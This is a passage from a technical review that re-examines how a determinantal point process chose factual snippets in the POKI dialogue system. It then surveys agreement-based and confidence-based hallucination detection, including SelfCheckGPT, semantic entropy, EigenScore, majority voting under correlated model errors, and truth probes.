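| GPT-2 large | 82% | 89% | 65% | 83% |
| Yelp reviews | 81% | 83% | 97% | 98% |

For the Wikipedia conversations, Majumder and colleagues also compared the snippets with the passage that the dataset supplies for each reply, using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The DPP raised the score from 74.2 to 81.3 for generated snippets and from 65.2 to 76.8 for retrieved ones. A false sentence on the right subject can also score well, so the increase is better evidence that the selected snippets are relevant than that they are true.

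Majumder, Jhamtani and colleagues concluded that the determinantal point process (DPP) selects more factual knowledge and thereby improves the final replies. Two of the four reviewers of the submitted version (2021) had asked how it could do this. One noted that the DPP considers only redundancy and relevance. The other wrote, "Either the information retrieved is factual or it isn't." The published version added pool sizes and an analysis of reply length, which reviewers had also requested, but it does not explain how the DPP selects more factual knowledge.

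### What the percentages imply

If the random choices represent the pool, 65 of every 100 generated snippets were true and 35 were false. Let *t* be the probability that the DPP picks a given true snippet and *f* the probability that it picks a given false one. Then

$$\frac{65\,t}{65\,t+35\,f}=0.83\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{t}{f}=\frac{0.83/0.17}{0.65/0.35}\approx 2.6$$

A true snippet was therefore about 2.6 times as likely as a false one to be selected. The same ratio for relevance was only 1.8. This is odd, because the method's kernel contains a relevance score but no measure of truth. Chance or another part of the system may have contributed.

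Even after selection, 17% of the generated snippets were false, compared with 2% of the retrieved ones. A randomly chosen review was also much less likely to be false than a generated snippet that the DPP had picked. POKI builds its final reply from a single snippet, so if the last ranking step doesn't take truth into account, about one reply in six would use a false snippet when GPT-2 is the source, and one in fifty when Yelp is.

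One reviewer asked whether using only retrieved text would be better. The ratings allow a partial answer. Among the generated snippets that the DPP chose, 89% were relevant and 83% were factual, so between 72% and 83% must have been both. For the retrieved snippets, the range is 81% to 83%. Generated snippets were therefore at most two points ahead of retrieved ones on this combined measure, and may have been as many as 11 points behind, despite their advantage in relevance.

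The retrieved snippets can't confirm or refute the effect, because almost none were false before selection. A preference of 2.6 to 1 for true snippets would have raised the share of true snippets from 97% to 98.8%, close to the reported 98%.

### How precise the figures are

Majumder and colleagues do not report how they divided the 200 snippets. An even split gives 50 for each combination of source and method if 200 is the total, or 100 if they rated 200 for each method. Fifty yes-or-no verdicts could not produce 65% or 83%, because each verdict would count for two percentage points. Those percentages could come from 100 snippets, or from 50 snippets with two raters each. Two people judged each of the system's replies, so the snippets may have had two raters as well. In that case the margin of error is closer to the one for 50 snippets, because a second rating of the same snippet adds little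 information about other snippets.

For two shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, each based on *n* independent snippets, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the change is

$$(p_2-p_1)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

| Change from random choice to DPP, in points | Reported | Interval for *n* = 50 | Interval for *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, factual | +18 | +1 to +35 | +6 to +30 |
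| Generated, relevant | +7 | −7 to +21 | −3 to +17 |
| Retrieved, factual | +1 | −5 to +7 | −3 to +5 |
| Retrieved, relevant | +2 | −13 to +17 | −9 to +13 |

Only the factual gain for generated snippets is distinguishable from zero, and with 50 snippets it barely is. The ratio of 2.6 is just as uncertain, with an interval of 1.0 to 6.7 for 50 snippets and 1.4 to 5.1 for 100. If several snippets came from the same conversation, they probably shared some errors, which would make the true intervals wider.

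According to the paper's appendix, all differences in the human evaluations are significant at the 5% level. A change from 97% to 98% is very unlikely to be significant in samples of this size, so the appendix is probably referring to the comparisons of whole replies.

### Other possible causes of the gain

The experiment compared the DPP with random choice. Unlike random choice, a DPP prefers relevant snippets and avoids similar ones. A third method that took only the most relevant snippets would have separated these two effects, but Majumder and colleagues did not include one.

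Relevance could raise the factual share if GPT-2 tended to make things up when it strayed from the subject, but the ratings limit how much this can explain. If every irrelevant snippet was false, then 65 of the 82 relevant snippets in every 100 were true, or 79%. Raising the relevant share from 82% to 89% would then lift the factual share only to about 71%, well short of 83%. This limit applies to relevance as the raters judged it, yes or no. GPT-2's relevance score is continuous and may have favoured true statements among the snippets rated relevant.

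The greedy search picks its first snippet by relevance alone, before it considers similarity. If that snippet was always true and the others were true only as often as those in the pool, 72% of a selection of five would be factual, and 69% of a selection of eight. But nobody outside the project knows which selected snippets the raters saw. If they saw only the first from each conversation, the experiment tested a relevance ranking, and diversity had no effect on the result.

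The system also used GPT-2 to compute how probable each generated snippet was together with the conversation, and kept the most likely ones. When the model has learned a fact, a probable statement is more often true than an improbable one, so this step could crudely filter out false snippets. It would explain part of the gain if the randomly chosen snippets had not gone through it.

The same uncertainty applies to the classifier that screened generated snippets. Its training labels came from *Adding Chit-Chat to Enhance Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Sun, Moon and colleagues, 2020), for which crowd workers judged 228,250 machine-written remarks for use in booking conversations. Workers had to label a remark "misleading" if it added information that was false or that they could not verify immediately. Even a true remark had to get this label if the worker would have needed a search engine to check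 it. One example of a misleading remark recommends a hotel called Arlo NoMad to someone visiting San Diego.

Only 2.6% of the remarks were labelled "misleading", while 56% were labelled "inappropriate", mostly because they did not fit the conversation or the role of an assistant. A classifier trained on these labels learns mainly to reject remarks that seem out of place. It may also learn to reject unfamiliar names and specific details, which would leave vaguer snippets that are harder to call false.

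To produce the whole gain by itself, the classifier would have had to reject about 66% of the false snippets and 10% of the true ones, which seems demanding for a model with so few examples of misleading remarks. It also could have contributed to the gain only if it screened the DPP's candidates and not the random ones. In the paper's description of the system, screening comes before selection, which suggests that both methods drew from the same screened pool. But the paper describes the random choice in half a sentence, and a different order of steps would change how to interpret the 18 points.

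### What counted as factual

The appendix defines the criteria for whole replies, such as "engaging" and "humanlike", but doesn't define factual correctness for snippets. This is a serious gap for reviews, because "The starters were delicious" is a matter of taste and only the customers know whether they waited forty minutes. Chen and colleagues required external evidence, so many such statements would be unverified under their definition. A factual share of 97% suggests that the raters accepted anything that wasn't plainly wrong, or assumed that customers told the truth.

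Generated snippets raise the same problem, because several of the prompts ask for opinions or hearsay. In one sample conversation, GPT-2 wrote that the restaurant Kohinoor has a vibrant environment in the evening and is best known for its starters. In another snippet, the writer claims to know many friends who like both English and Indian food. That claim is false because GPT-2 wrote it, but the snippet isn't obviously wrong about food in Cambridge, so two careful raters could disagree about whether to call it factual.

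The factual share could therefore have risen because the DPP picked more opinions and fewer checkable claims. In the museum example, a system that replaced "An adult ticket costs £12" with "The museum is a lovely day out" would score better without telling the visitor anything about the price. Separate counts of true, false and unverifiable claims would have shown whether this happened.

### Ratings of replies and the user study

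Most of the human evaluation in the paper assessed finished replies. Raters compared 300 pairs of replies for coherence, engagement, interest and human likeness, and preferred POKI's by large margins. In booking conversations, they found POKI's reply more engaging in 94.3% of comparisons with SimpleTOD, a dialogue model without added snippets, and SimpleTOD's more engaging in 4.5%.

Factual correctness was not among the rating criteria, and some questions were worded so that convincing errors could raise a reply's score. One was "Which version seems more well informed and confident in the information?" A false claim about a boat trip makes a reply about the museum seem better informed. In booking conversations, raters found POKI's replies more interesting than those written by people, by 49.7% to 45.6%, although one in six of POKI's generated snippets was false.

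Majumder and colleagues recruited 60 people for the user study. Half talked to POKI and half to the best baseline, which was Rewriter for bookings and BART for Wikipedia topics.

| | Reached their goal | Average turns when successful | Would use the system again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings, Rewriter | 69% | 8 | 56% |
| Bookings, POKI | 86% | 4 | 76% |
| Wikipedia topics, BART | 56% | 10 | 48% |
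| Wikipedia topics, POKI | 76% | 16 | 71% |

The longer conversations about Wikipedia topics count in POKI's favour, because users could stop whenever they liked. But users judged for themselves whether they had reached their goal, and the researchers chose goals that did not depend on specific information such as flight times or whether a table was free. A user looking for something to do in Cambridge could report success after choosing a museum that didn't exist. One participant praised a conversation for teaching them about Korean films and art forms, but the study did not check whether this information was true.

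The study also did not include a version of POKI that chose its snippets at random. Its results therefore support adding snippets to replies but provide little evidence about how to choose them.

### The argument premise by premise

The ratings leave open what caused the gain, so it is worth asking whether diversity could have caused it. An argument that it did might run as follows:

1. A DPP tends to reject a snippet that closely resembles one it has already chosen.
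2. False snippets resemble other snippets in the pool more than true ones do.
3. When a true and a false snippet resemble each other, the DPP keeps the true one.
4. The selection therefore has a higher factual share than the pool.

The first premise follows from the determinant, but the second depends on which statements the model repeats. In the museum example, snippets A and B both say that entry is free, and C says that a ticket costs £12 and includes a boat trip. The DPP assigns the highest probability to the pair A and C, whichever of them is true.

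| Factual share | A and B true, C false | A and B false, C true |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 67% | 33% |
| Two most relevant snippets, A and B | 100% | 0% |
| Pair chosen by the DPP, A and C | 50% | 50% |

If A and B are both correct, selecting for diversity lowers the factual share from 67% to 50%, because it drops one of them and keeps the false snippet. A plain relevance ranking would have done better. If A and B share an error, selecting for diversity raises the share from 33% to 50%, because it drops one of the two false snippets. The DPP's pair has coverage in both cases, since one of its two snippets is correct, whereas A and B have coverage only if entry is free.

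The same reasoning gives a rule for larger pools. Suppose the pool consists of groups of snippets that make the same statement, and the method takes one snippet from each group. If the true groups have *m<sub>T</sub>* members on average and the false groups have *m<sub>F</sub>*, the odds that a snippet is true change by the factor

$$\frac{\text{odds in the selection}}{\text{odds in the pool}}=\frac{m_F}{m_T}$$

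For diversity alone to produce the factor of 2.6, GPT-2 would have had to repeat each false statement 2.6 times as often as each true one. Majumder and colleagues did not report how often statements recurred. Names, dates and prices would normally show the reverse, because wrong guesses can vary widely while right answers agree. Agreement-based selection relies on that pattern and keeps the repeated statements that a diversity rule thins out. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a 2026 discussion of variety in model outputs, even treats variation in answers to factual questions as the failure itself.

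Some errors do repeat. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took each wrong answer that a model gave when it chose the most likely words, and sampled 15 more answers to the same question. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. As the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models grew, the number of self-consistent errors on science questions stayed about the same or rose slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of larger models' errors, and it becomes more common for A and B to share an error.

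That still doesn't establish the second premise, which requires errors to repeat more often than truths, because larger models presumably repeat their correct answers at least as reliably as their errors. GPT-2 large is also smaller than any of the models that Tan and colleagues tested, so its errors were probably among the more varied.

Mixing snippets from several models would probably weaken the case for diversity-based selection. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. True statements would therefore tend to form the larger groups in a mixed pool, and a diversity rule would remove more of them. This would not apply to errors that the models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of such errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, though from only 46 questions.

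The third premise concerns pairs such as "An adult ticket costs £8" and "An adult ticket costs £12". Their wording is nearly identical, so a similarity-based kernel treats them as near-copies, and the selection keeps the one with the higher relevance score. This favours the true snippet only if true snippets tend to have higher relevance scores. In that case the filtering comes from the relevance scores, and ranking the snippets by relevance alone would achieve the same.

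A diversity rule also favors outliers. An invented snippet that resembles no other gets no penalty for repetition, which is how the boat trip gets into the selection. The relevance score excludes invented snippets only if they are off topic.

### Evidence from later experiments

No published study appears to have repeated the snippet ratings with a newer model. Later experiments provide partial evidence, because several include the relevance-only method that was missing in 2022. But they measure answers or coverage rather than whether snippets are true, and nearly all use retrieved text.

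The tests by Li and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison. Their DPP with relevance and diversity beat random choice on all five datasets, and ranking by relevance alone achieved most of that improvement:

| | NQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER | FM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of the DPP over random choice, in points | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| Gain from relevance alone, in points | 3.5 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 4.7 |

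Relevance accounts for between two thirds and all of the gain. If the DPP had been compared only with random choice, the whole gain would have appeared to come from the DPP. The study also tested LexRank, an older method for choosing sentences that resemble many others. It matched the diversity-only DPP on NQ and beat it on the other four datasets (86.5% to 78.4% on FEVER, for example). Similarity to other sentences was a better sign of usefulness than difference from them, at least when a retriever had already filtered the pool for relevance.

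*Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison. Each method chose five passages from the same pool of about 100, so only the selection could cause a difference. On HotpotQA, where each question needs two passages, the reader model Qwen3.8-27B answered 50.8% of questions correctly with the most relevant passages and 45.9% with those chosen by a greedy DPP whose kernel included relevance.

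They then added near-copies to the pools by shuffling the sentences of existing passages. Half of the copies came from passages needed to answer the question. The table shows how much of the necessary evidence the selections contained.

| Selection method | Original pools | Pools with the most near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant | 78.7% | 52.6% |
| Greedy DPP | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| MMR, best setting | 78.0% | 74.6% |

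In the original pools, diversity replaced useful passages with less relevant ones. When the pools contained many near-copies, relevance ranking selected several versions of one useful passage and missed the other useful one. MMR began to outperform relevance ranking when only one to three in every thousand pairs of passages were near-copies. Pools of generated snippets may well be more repetitive than that, so diversity could help more with them than with a clean collection of documents.

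Brouillette and colleagues therefore propose to diversify only when the top passages contain fewer distinct items than the question requires. They estimate the number of distinct items with the Vendi score, which is close to 1 for five copies of the same passage and 5 for five unrelated ones. Their rule never diversifies for a question that needs a single passage, which makes sense when the repeated passage is correct. In a generated pool, however, the repeated passage may be false, and then only a different answer can provide coverage. Their experiment doesn't test this case, because the copies repeated genuine evidence.

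Better answers also don't prove that a selection contains less false text. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) used invented events, which models could not have learned about in training, and supplied only documents that supported the correct answer. Exact copies and paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve the answers, but documents of different kinds, such as a news report, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, increased correctness by 17% to 47%. The improvement persisted when the researchers excluded documents that contained the answer in the same or nearly the same words. Since there were no false documents to remove, variety must have helped in another way, perhaps by presenting the fact in a form that was easier for the model to use.

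Other work reports gains in coverage. *Diversity Enhances an LLM's Performance in RAG and Long-context Task* (2025) found that choosing varied sentences made the selection 2% to 5% more likely to include the correct answer. *Plan-and-Refine* (2025) separates generating varied responses from judging them. Its system drafts a varied set of responses, and a reward model, trained to score responses, then picks the most factual and complete one.

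### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would give every selection method the same screened pool of generated snippets for each conversation and have each method select the same number. The methods would be random choice, the highest relevance scores, the highest likelihood, a DPP with equal relevance scores for all snippets, and the full DPP. People who didn't know which method had chosen a snippet would check its claims against outside evidence and mark them as true, false or unverifiable. They would also record whether each selection contained a correct answer.

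If ranking by relevance alone selected as large a share of factual snippets as the full DPP, diversity would have added nothing to that share. If the DPP selected a larger share, the difference would measure what diversity adds beyond relevance. Ranking by likelihood would show whether the model's confidence could explain the gain.

The samples would have to be much larger than in 2022. About 90 independent snippets per method give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 83%. Detecting a difference between 78% and 83%, which is closer to what diversity might add to relevance, takes about 1,000. A newer model makes fewer errors, so testing it would require even more. If 3.7% of its claims were false, as in the biographies that gpt-5-thinking wrote without browsing, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 1,200 claims per method.

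A second stage could test the mechanism directly by adding near-copies, as Brouillette and colleagues did, but using snippets already known to be true or false. The pool could start with ten different snippets, six of them true. Adding ten near-copies of the false snippets would lower the pool's factual share to 30%, and adding ten of the true ones instead would raise it to 80%. A method that removes repetition without regard to truth should return the share to about 60% in both cases. If the share after DPP selection stayed well above 60% in both, the DPP's scores would have to be correlated with truth.

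## Selection by agreement and by the model's own confidence

Agreement-based selection samples many answers to the same question and keeps the statements that recur, whereas a diversity rule drops them. It assumes that a model repeats the facts it has stored while its guesses vary from one sample to the next. Other methods need only one answer and estimate the model's confidence in it, for example from the probability of its words. Neither approach uses outside text, so both rely on differences between the model's true and false statements.

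### Keeping what recurs

The approach began with reasoning problems. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), Xuezhi Wang and colleagues combined majority voting with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their method, self-consistency, samples several solutions at a temperature above zero, ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. It works best when a program can easily match the answers, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters.

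Passages are harder to match, because two samples rarely make the same points in the same words. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) therefore designed SelfCheckGPT, which checks one passage against others. The model writes a main passage and then *N* more from the same prompt. In one version, a language inference model estimates how likely each extra passage *S<sup>n</sup>* is to contradict a given sentence *r* of the main one, and the average is the sentence's score:

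$$\text{score}(r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}P(\text{contradiction}\mid r,S^{n})$$

A filter can then delete the sentences with high scores and keep the rest of the passage.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures disagreement about a whole question. The system samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other. If a share *p*(*c*) of the answers falls into group *c*, the entropy is

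$$-\sum_{c}p(c)\log p(c)$$

Suppose three of five samples state in different words that the Ellery Ferry Museum is free, one gives a price of £8 and one a price of £12. The entropy across these three groups is 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers matched and 1.61 if all five differed. This calculation counts the answers in each group, while the original version weights each answer by its probability. Low entropy is a reason to trust the largest group's answer. If the entropy is high, it may be better to abstain or search.

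### Newer models and longer answers

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 ways of detecting false answers on 17 datasets in *OpenHalDet*. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 50%. The table includes three methods that sample five answers and four that use a single answer.

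| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, questions | Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | Qwen3-14B, questions | Qwen3-14B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, with language inference | 73.7% | 64.4% | 62.9% | 58.9% |
| Semantic entropy | 62.5% | 52.1% | 58.7% | 52.0% |
| EigenScore | 62.0% | 50.8% | 59.8% | 50.1% |
| Token probability | 76.0% | 64.4% | 67.2% | 54.1% |
| Model judges its answer true or false | 71.6% | 63.6% | 73.9% | 61.6% |
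| Model states its confidence | 68.5% | 55.9% | 64.4% | 54.2% |
| Probe of internal states (SAPLMA) | 81.0% | 66.6% | 74.0% | 65.0% |

On questions, none of the three sampling methods beat the probability of the words in a single answer, although they take several times as much computation. All the methods did worse on summaries, where an error is a statement that the source document doesn't support. Semantic entropy was barely better than chance there, presumably because five summaries almost never mean exactly the same thing. Each summary then forms its own group, so the entropy is high for good and bad summaries alike. SelfCheckGPT held up better, probably because it compares one sentence at a time.

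These are small open models, since some of the methods need access to a model's internal states. For leading commercial models, the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues suggests that keeping an answer only if a second answer matched it would still let through roughly a third to two thirds of the errors, depending on the model.

### EigenScore and the determinant

EigenScore measures agreement with a determinant, the same quantity that a DPP uses to measure variety. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, sample ten answers to a question and represent each by the model's internal state at the answer's last token, taken from a middle layer. They compute the covariance matrix Σ of the *K* = 10 vectors, and the score is

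$$E=\frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I)$$

The constant α = 0.001 keeps the determinant above zero when answers are identical. For two answers that each have a variance of 1, a covariance of 0.95 gives a determinant of about 0.10 and a score of −1.15, while a covariance of 0.2 gives a determinant of 0.96 and a score of −0.02. A higher score means that the answers differ more, which Chen, Liu and colleagues treat as a sign of hallucination.

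With LLaMA-7B, EigenScore reached an AUROC of 81.5% on the SQuAD reading questions, compared with 74.9% for word overlap between samples and 57.5% for token probability. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, token probability did slightly better than EigenScore. The much weaker results in *OpenHalDet* may be due partly to its settings. It used five samples at a temperature of 1 instead of ten at 0.5, and by default it averaged the internal states over all tokens. In the earlier *INSIDE* experiments, more samples helped, up to about 15, and the last token's internal state worked better than an average.

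EigenScore and a DPP apply the determinant to different sets. EigenScore uses every sample the model produced for one question, before any selection. A large determinant there is a warning, because it means the samples disagree and the model has no settled answer. A DPP uses the chosen subset, where a large determinant is the goal and the variety comes from the selection rule.

The effect of variety on accuracy also depends on whether the snippets answer the same question. Snippets about a museum's price, opening hours and history can all be true, so variety among them does not reduce accuracy. If five snippets give different birthdays for the same person, at most one can be right, so at most 20% of the snippets are factual. Choosing all five makes sense only if a later step can check them, because a larger set is more likely to include the right date. A system could therefore first measure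 how much the answers to each question differ, then apply a diversity rule across questions.

EigenScore rates an error as safe if the model makes it in every sample. To reduce such errors, Chen, Liu and colleagues clipped the most extreme 0.2% of internal activations at each end during generation, which should make the model less overconfident. This raised AUROC by at most 1.8 points.

### The arithmetic of voting

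The case for voting rests on a result from the eighteenth century, Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of five samples judges a true-or-false claim correctly with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{5-k}$$

| Chance that one sample is right | Majority of five with independent errors | Majority of five with identical errors |
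|---|---|---|
| 65% | 76% | 65% |
| 35% | 24% | 35% |

Voting amplifies the samples' existing tendency, so it raises accuracy when a model is usually right, lowers it when the model is usually wrong and leaves it unchanged when all the samples make the same errors.

For a fixed question, samples from one model are independent, because the system makes new random choices each time. But *p*, the chance that a sample is right, differs from question to question. Suppose half the claims are easy and half are hard, and a model is right 95% of the time on the easy ones and 35% of the time on the hard ones. One sample is right 65% of the time overall. A majority of five is right on 99.9% of the easy claims but only 24% of the hard ones, which averages 62%, so voting makes this model slightly less accurate.

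More samples would not help. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of votes grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of cases in which a single vote is more likely to be wrong than right. In the example, that share is half of the claims, so accuracy would fall towards 50%.

Selection by agreement tolerates more errors on open questions, because the true answer only needs to be more frequent than each false one. Suppose a model gives the right name 35% of the time and each of 13 wrong names 5% of the time. A filter that keeps names occurring at least twice in five samples will keep an average of 0.57 true and 0.29 false names per question. About two thirds of the names it keeps are therefore true, compared with 35% of the samples. If all the wrong answers were the same name, that name would usually outnumber the true one.

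### How often models share errors

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models accept or reject statements, solutions to mathematical problems and computer programs. They treat each vote as the outcome of a hidden score, partly common to all voters and partly the voter's own. The correlation ρ is the common part's share of the variance. If one voter is right with probability *p* above one half, even an unlimited number of votes leaves an error rate of

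$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

When Li and Hai sampled the same model repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, the median correlation between samples was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. A majority vote of three such samples was hardly better than a single sample. Between open models from different families, the correlation was still about 0.6. At that level, a majority of voters who are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong 14% of the time, however many voted. These figures come from accept-or-reject decisions, and the same models might vary more when they write their own answers.

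In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested a filter of this kind on factual claims. They created false claims by altering a number or a name in true claims from FEVER. Three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, judged each claim without reference text. All three accepted 15.9% of the altered-number claims that GPT-4o could recognise as false, whereas independent errors would have produced about 5%. For altered names, the rate was 3.1%, compared with 0.2% expected from independent errors.

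Their acceptance rates also show how much a filter gains by requiring unanimity. Half of the claims were true before filtering.

| Type of change | Rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Factual share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Majority | 58.1% | 42.7% | 58% |
| Numbers | Unanimous | 27.3% | 20.1% | 58% |
| Names | Majority | 63.9% | 11.9% | 84% |
| Names | Unanimous | 39.4% | 3.5% | 92% |

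Requiring all three judges to agree made the accepted claims about names more reliable, but for numbers it discarded more than half of the accepted claims without changing the share that were factual. The models' errors on numbers had a correlation of 0.40. *Odds Law* gives a formula by which *n* votes with correlation γ are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent votes, so the three judges' votes on numbers were equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes.

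A panel of larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters each, unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, while the panel of smaller models accepted 10.

Shared errors can be even more common on specialist questions with fixed options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed the same question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions a model gave the correct answer but the vote didn't select it.

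It isn't clear how to choose models that fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they have the same developer or architecture, and if they are more accurate. But according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. It proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to err together, and using a small set of trusted labels to decide whether this works better than a plain majority.

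Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and found that how similar two models' open-ended writing was in meaning made practically no difference to how often they shared mistakes. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, corrected for how often other models gave that answer. On this scale, the pairs whose writing was most similar in meaning averaged 0.141, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.139.

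Another measure did better. A program compresses two texts separately, giving a smaller and a larger file, and then compresses both texts together. The sizes of the three files give the distance between the texts:

$$\frac{C_{\text{both}}-C_{\text{smaller}}}{C_{\text{larger}}}$$

The value is low if the texts share patterns that a compression program can reuse. After Tieman and Markou removed the effect of how often each character occurs, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. The overall association was modest (rank correlation −0.22 after they controlled for capability and meaning). Shared failure was flat across differences in meaning, which is a problem for any method that seeks independent evidence by choosing sources whose text differs in meaning.

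*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models can select more correct answers than agreement among repeated samples from one model, even when agreement within the one model predicts correctness better. Repeated samples indicate how confident the model is, but they also repeat its errors.

### Repetition with a judge

Voting uses the same samples to produce answers and to choose among them. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) separates the two steps. If each run is right with probability *p*, then *N* independent runs are all wrong with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. At *p* = 0.33, the probability that ten runs are all wrong is less than 2%.

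A judge, which can be another call to a language model, then has to find the right answer. If it accepts a right answer with probability *q*<sup>+</sup> and a wrong one with probability *q*<sup>−</sup>, the share of wrong answers among those it accepts is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,q^{-}}{p\,q^{+}+(1-p)\,q^{-}}$$

With *p* = 0.33, *q*<sup>+</sup> = 0.75 and *q*<sup>−</sup> = 0.25, 40% of the accepted answers are wrong. Each accepted answer then goes to a further panel of *K* judge calls and is kept only if a majority of them accept it. If the votes are independent, 17 votes per answer reduce the share of wrong answers to 0.8%.

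In the experiments, Qwen3-4B had to return a particular word from a sentence in the prompt, such as the seventh. The results matched the theory closely. But the judge was a program that randomly flipped the correct verdict in a quarter of cases, so its errors were independent by design.

Open factual claims violate several of the proof's conditions. One is that there must be a fixed rule for deciding whether an answer is correct. A program can find the seventh word by counting, but no such rule can determine when a little-known composer was born, so the judge has to know the date. The model must also have some chance of producing the right answer, and that chance may be negligible for a fact it never stored.

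The weakest assumption is that the judge's votes are independent. Suppose instead that the judge has fixed opinions, and always accepts the same quarter of the wrong answers and rejects the same quarter of the right ones. Its average accuracy is unchanged, but after 17 votes, 40% of the accepted answers are still wrong. The near-perfect correlation that Li and Hai measured within single models suggests that real judges are closer to this case than to casting independent votes.

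The guarantee against an empty result can also mislead, because the theorem defines failure as the judge accepting nothing. Accepting a wrong answer doesn't count as a failure, but the relevant measure for a filter is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

### Signs of confidence in a single answer

The confidence signal that takes the least compute is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. It reflects wording as well as content, so a true statement in unusual words can score low. A system can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and measure the probability the model assigns to "true", a method called P(True). A third option is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal states whether a statement is true. Training a probe requires labelled examples and access to those states.

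Tan and colleagues tested whether these signals can detect errors that a model repeats in every sample. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 84.6% | 62.4% |
| P(True) | 80.2% | 68.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 92.3% | 52.2% |
| Probe trained on another dataset | 89.9% | 74.0% |
| Same probe, plus one on a second model | 92.6% | 80.2% |

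Among the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy went from best to nearly useless on repeated errors. This follows almost by definition, since semantic entropy measures how much answers vary in meaning, and repeated errors vary little. For some models its score fell well below 50%, because correct answers sometimes vary and can then look less reliable than a repeated mistake. The other signals also weakened but remained somewhat informative.

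The probe improved when it also used the internal states of a second model, Llama 3.1 70B. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, this raised AUROC on repeated errors from 82.5% to 87.9%. A probe using only Llama's states reached 87.4%, so most of the gain came from using a stronger model.

A filter for snippets must also work on text whose prompt and author are unknown. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, compared 18 methods on single claims from nine datasets, including claims extracted from long passages. Their own method, INTRA, works in three steps:

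1. In each middle layer, it combines the internal states of a claim's tokens into one vector, with learned weights for the tokens.
2. A linear classifier turns each layer's vector into a probability that the claim is true.
3. A regression combines the layers' probabilities, after rescaling, into one score.

Averaged over three small models, INTRA reached an AUROC of 73.3%, compared with 72.0% for asking the model to reason and state a score, and 68.8% for the probability of the claim's text. GPT-4.1 reached 84.0% without search, so a larger model improved the result much more than a better probe did. Text probability failed on the rarest subjects. Asking for a score worked well on these subjects, but in languages other than English the models refused or gave no usable score in up to 58% of cases.

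A filter with an AUROC of 73% rejects many true claims. If the scores of true and false claims followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the false claims would also reject about 48% of the true ones. With an AUROC of 84%, catching the same share of false claims would still mean rejecting about 29% of the true ones.

### Agreement as a reason not to search

Even a weak signal can help a system decide when to do more work. In PAIRS, a system by Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), Qwen2.5-7B answers each question twice from memory, first directly and then with a background passage that it has written added to its prompt. If the two answers match, the system returns the answer and skips the search. Otherwise, it searches with both the question and the passage, and keeps the three documents closest to both.

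PAIRS searched for 75.5% of the questions in six datasets. It scored 35.0% on exact match, compared with 33.7% for ordinary RAG and 21.2% for the model without search. The same retrieval method scored 35.6% when used for every question, so skipping searches lowered the score by 0.6 points.

| Questions | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Memory answers agreed, no search | 50.5% |
| Same questions, with search | 53.5% |
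| Memory answers differed, with search | 29.6% |

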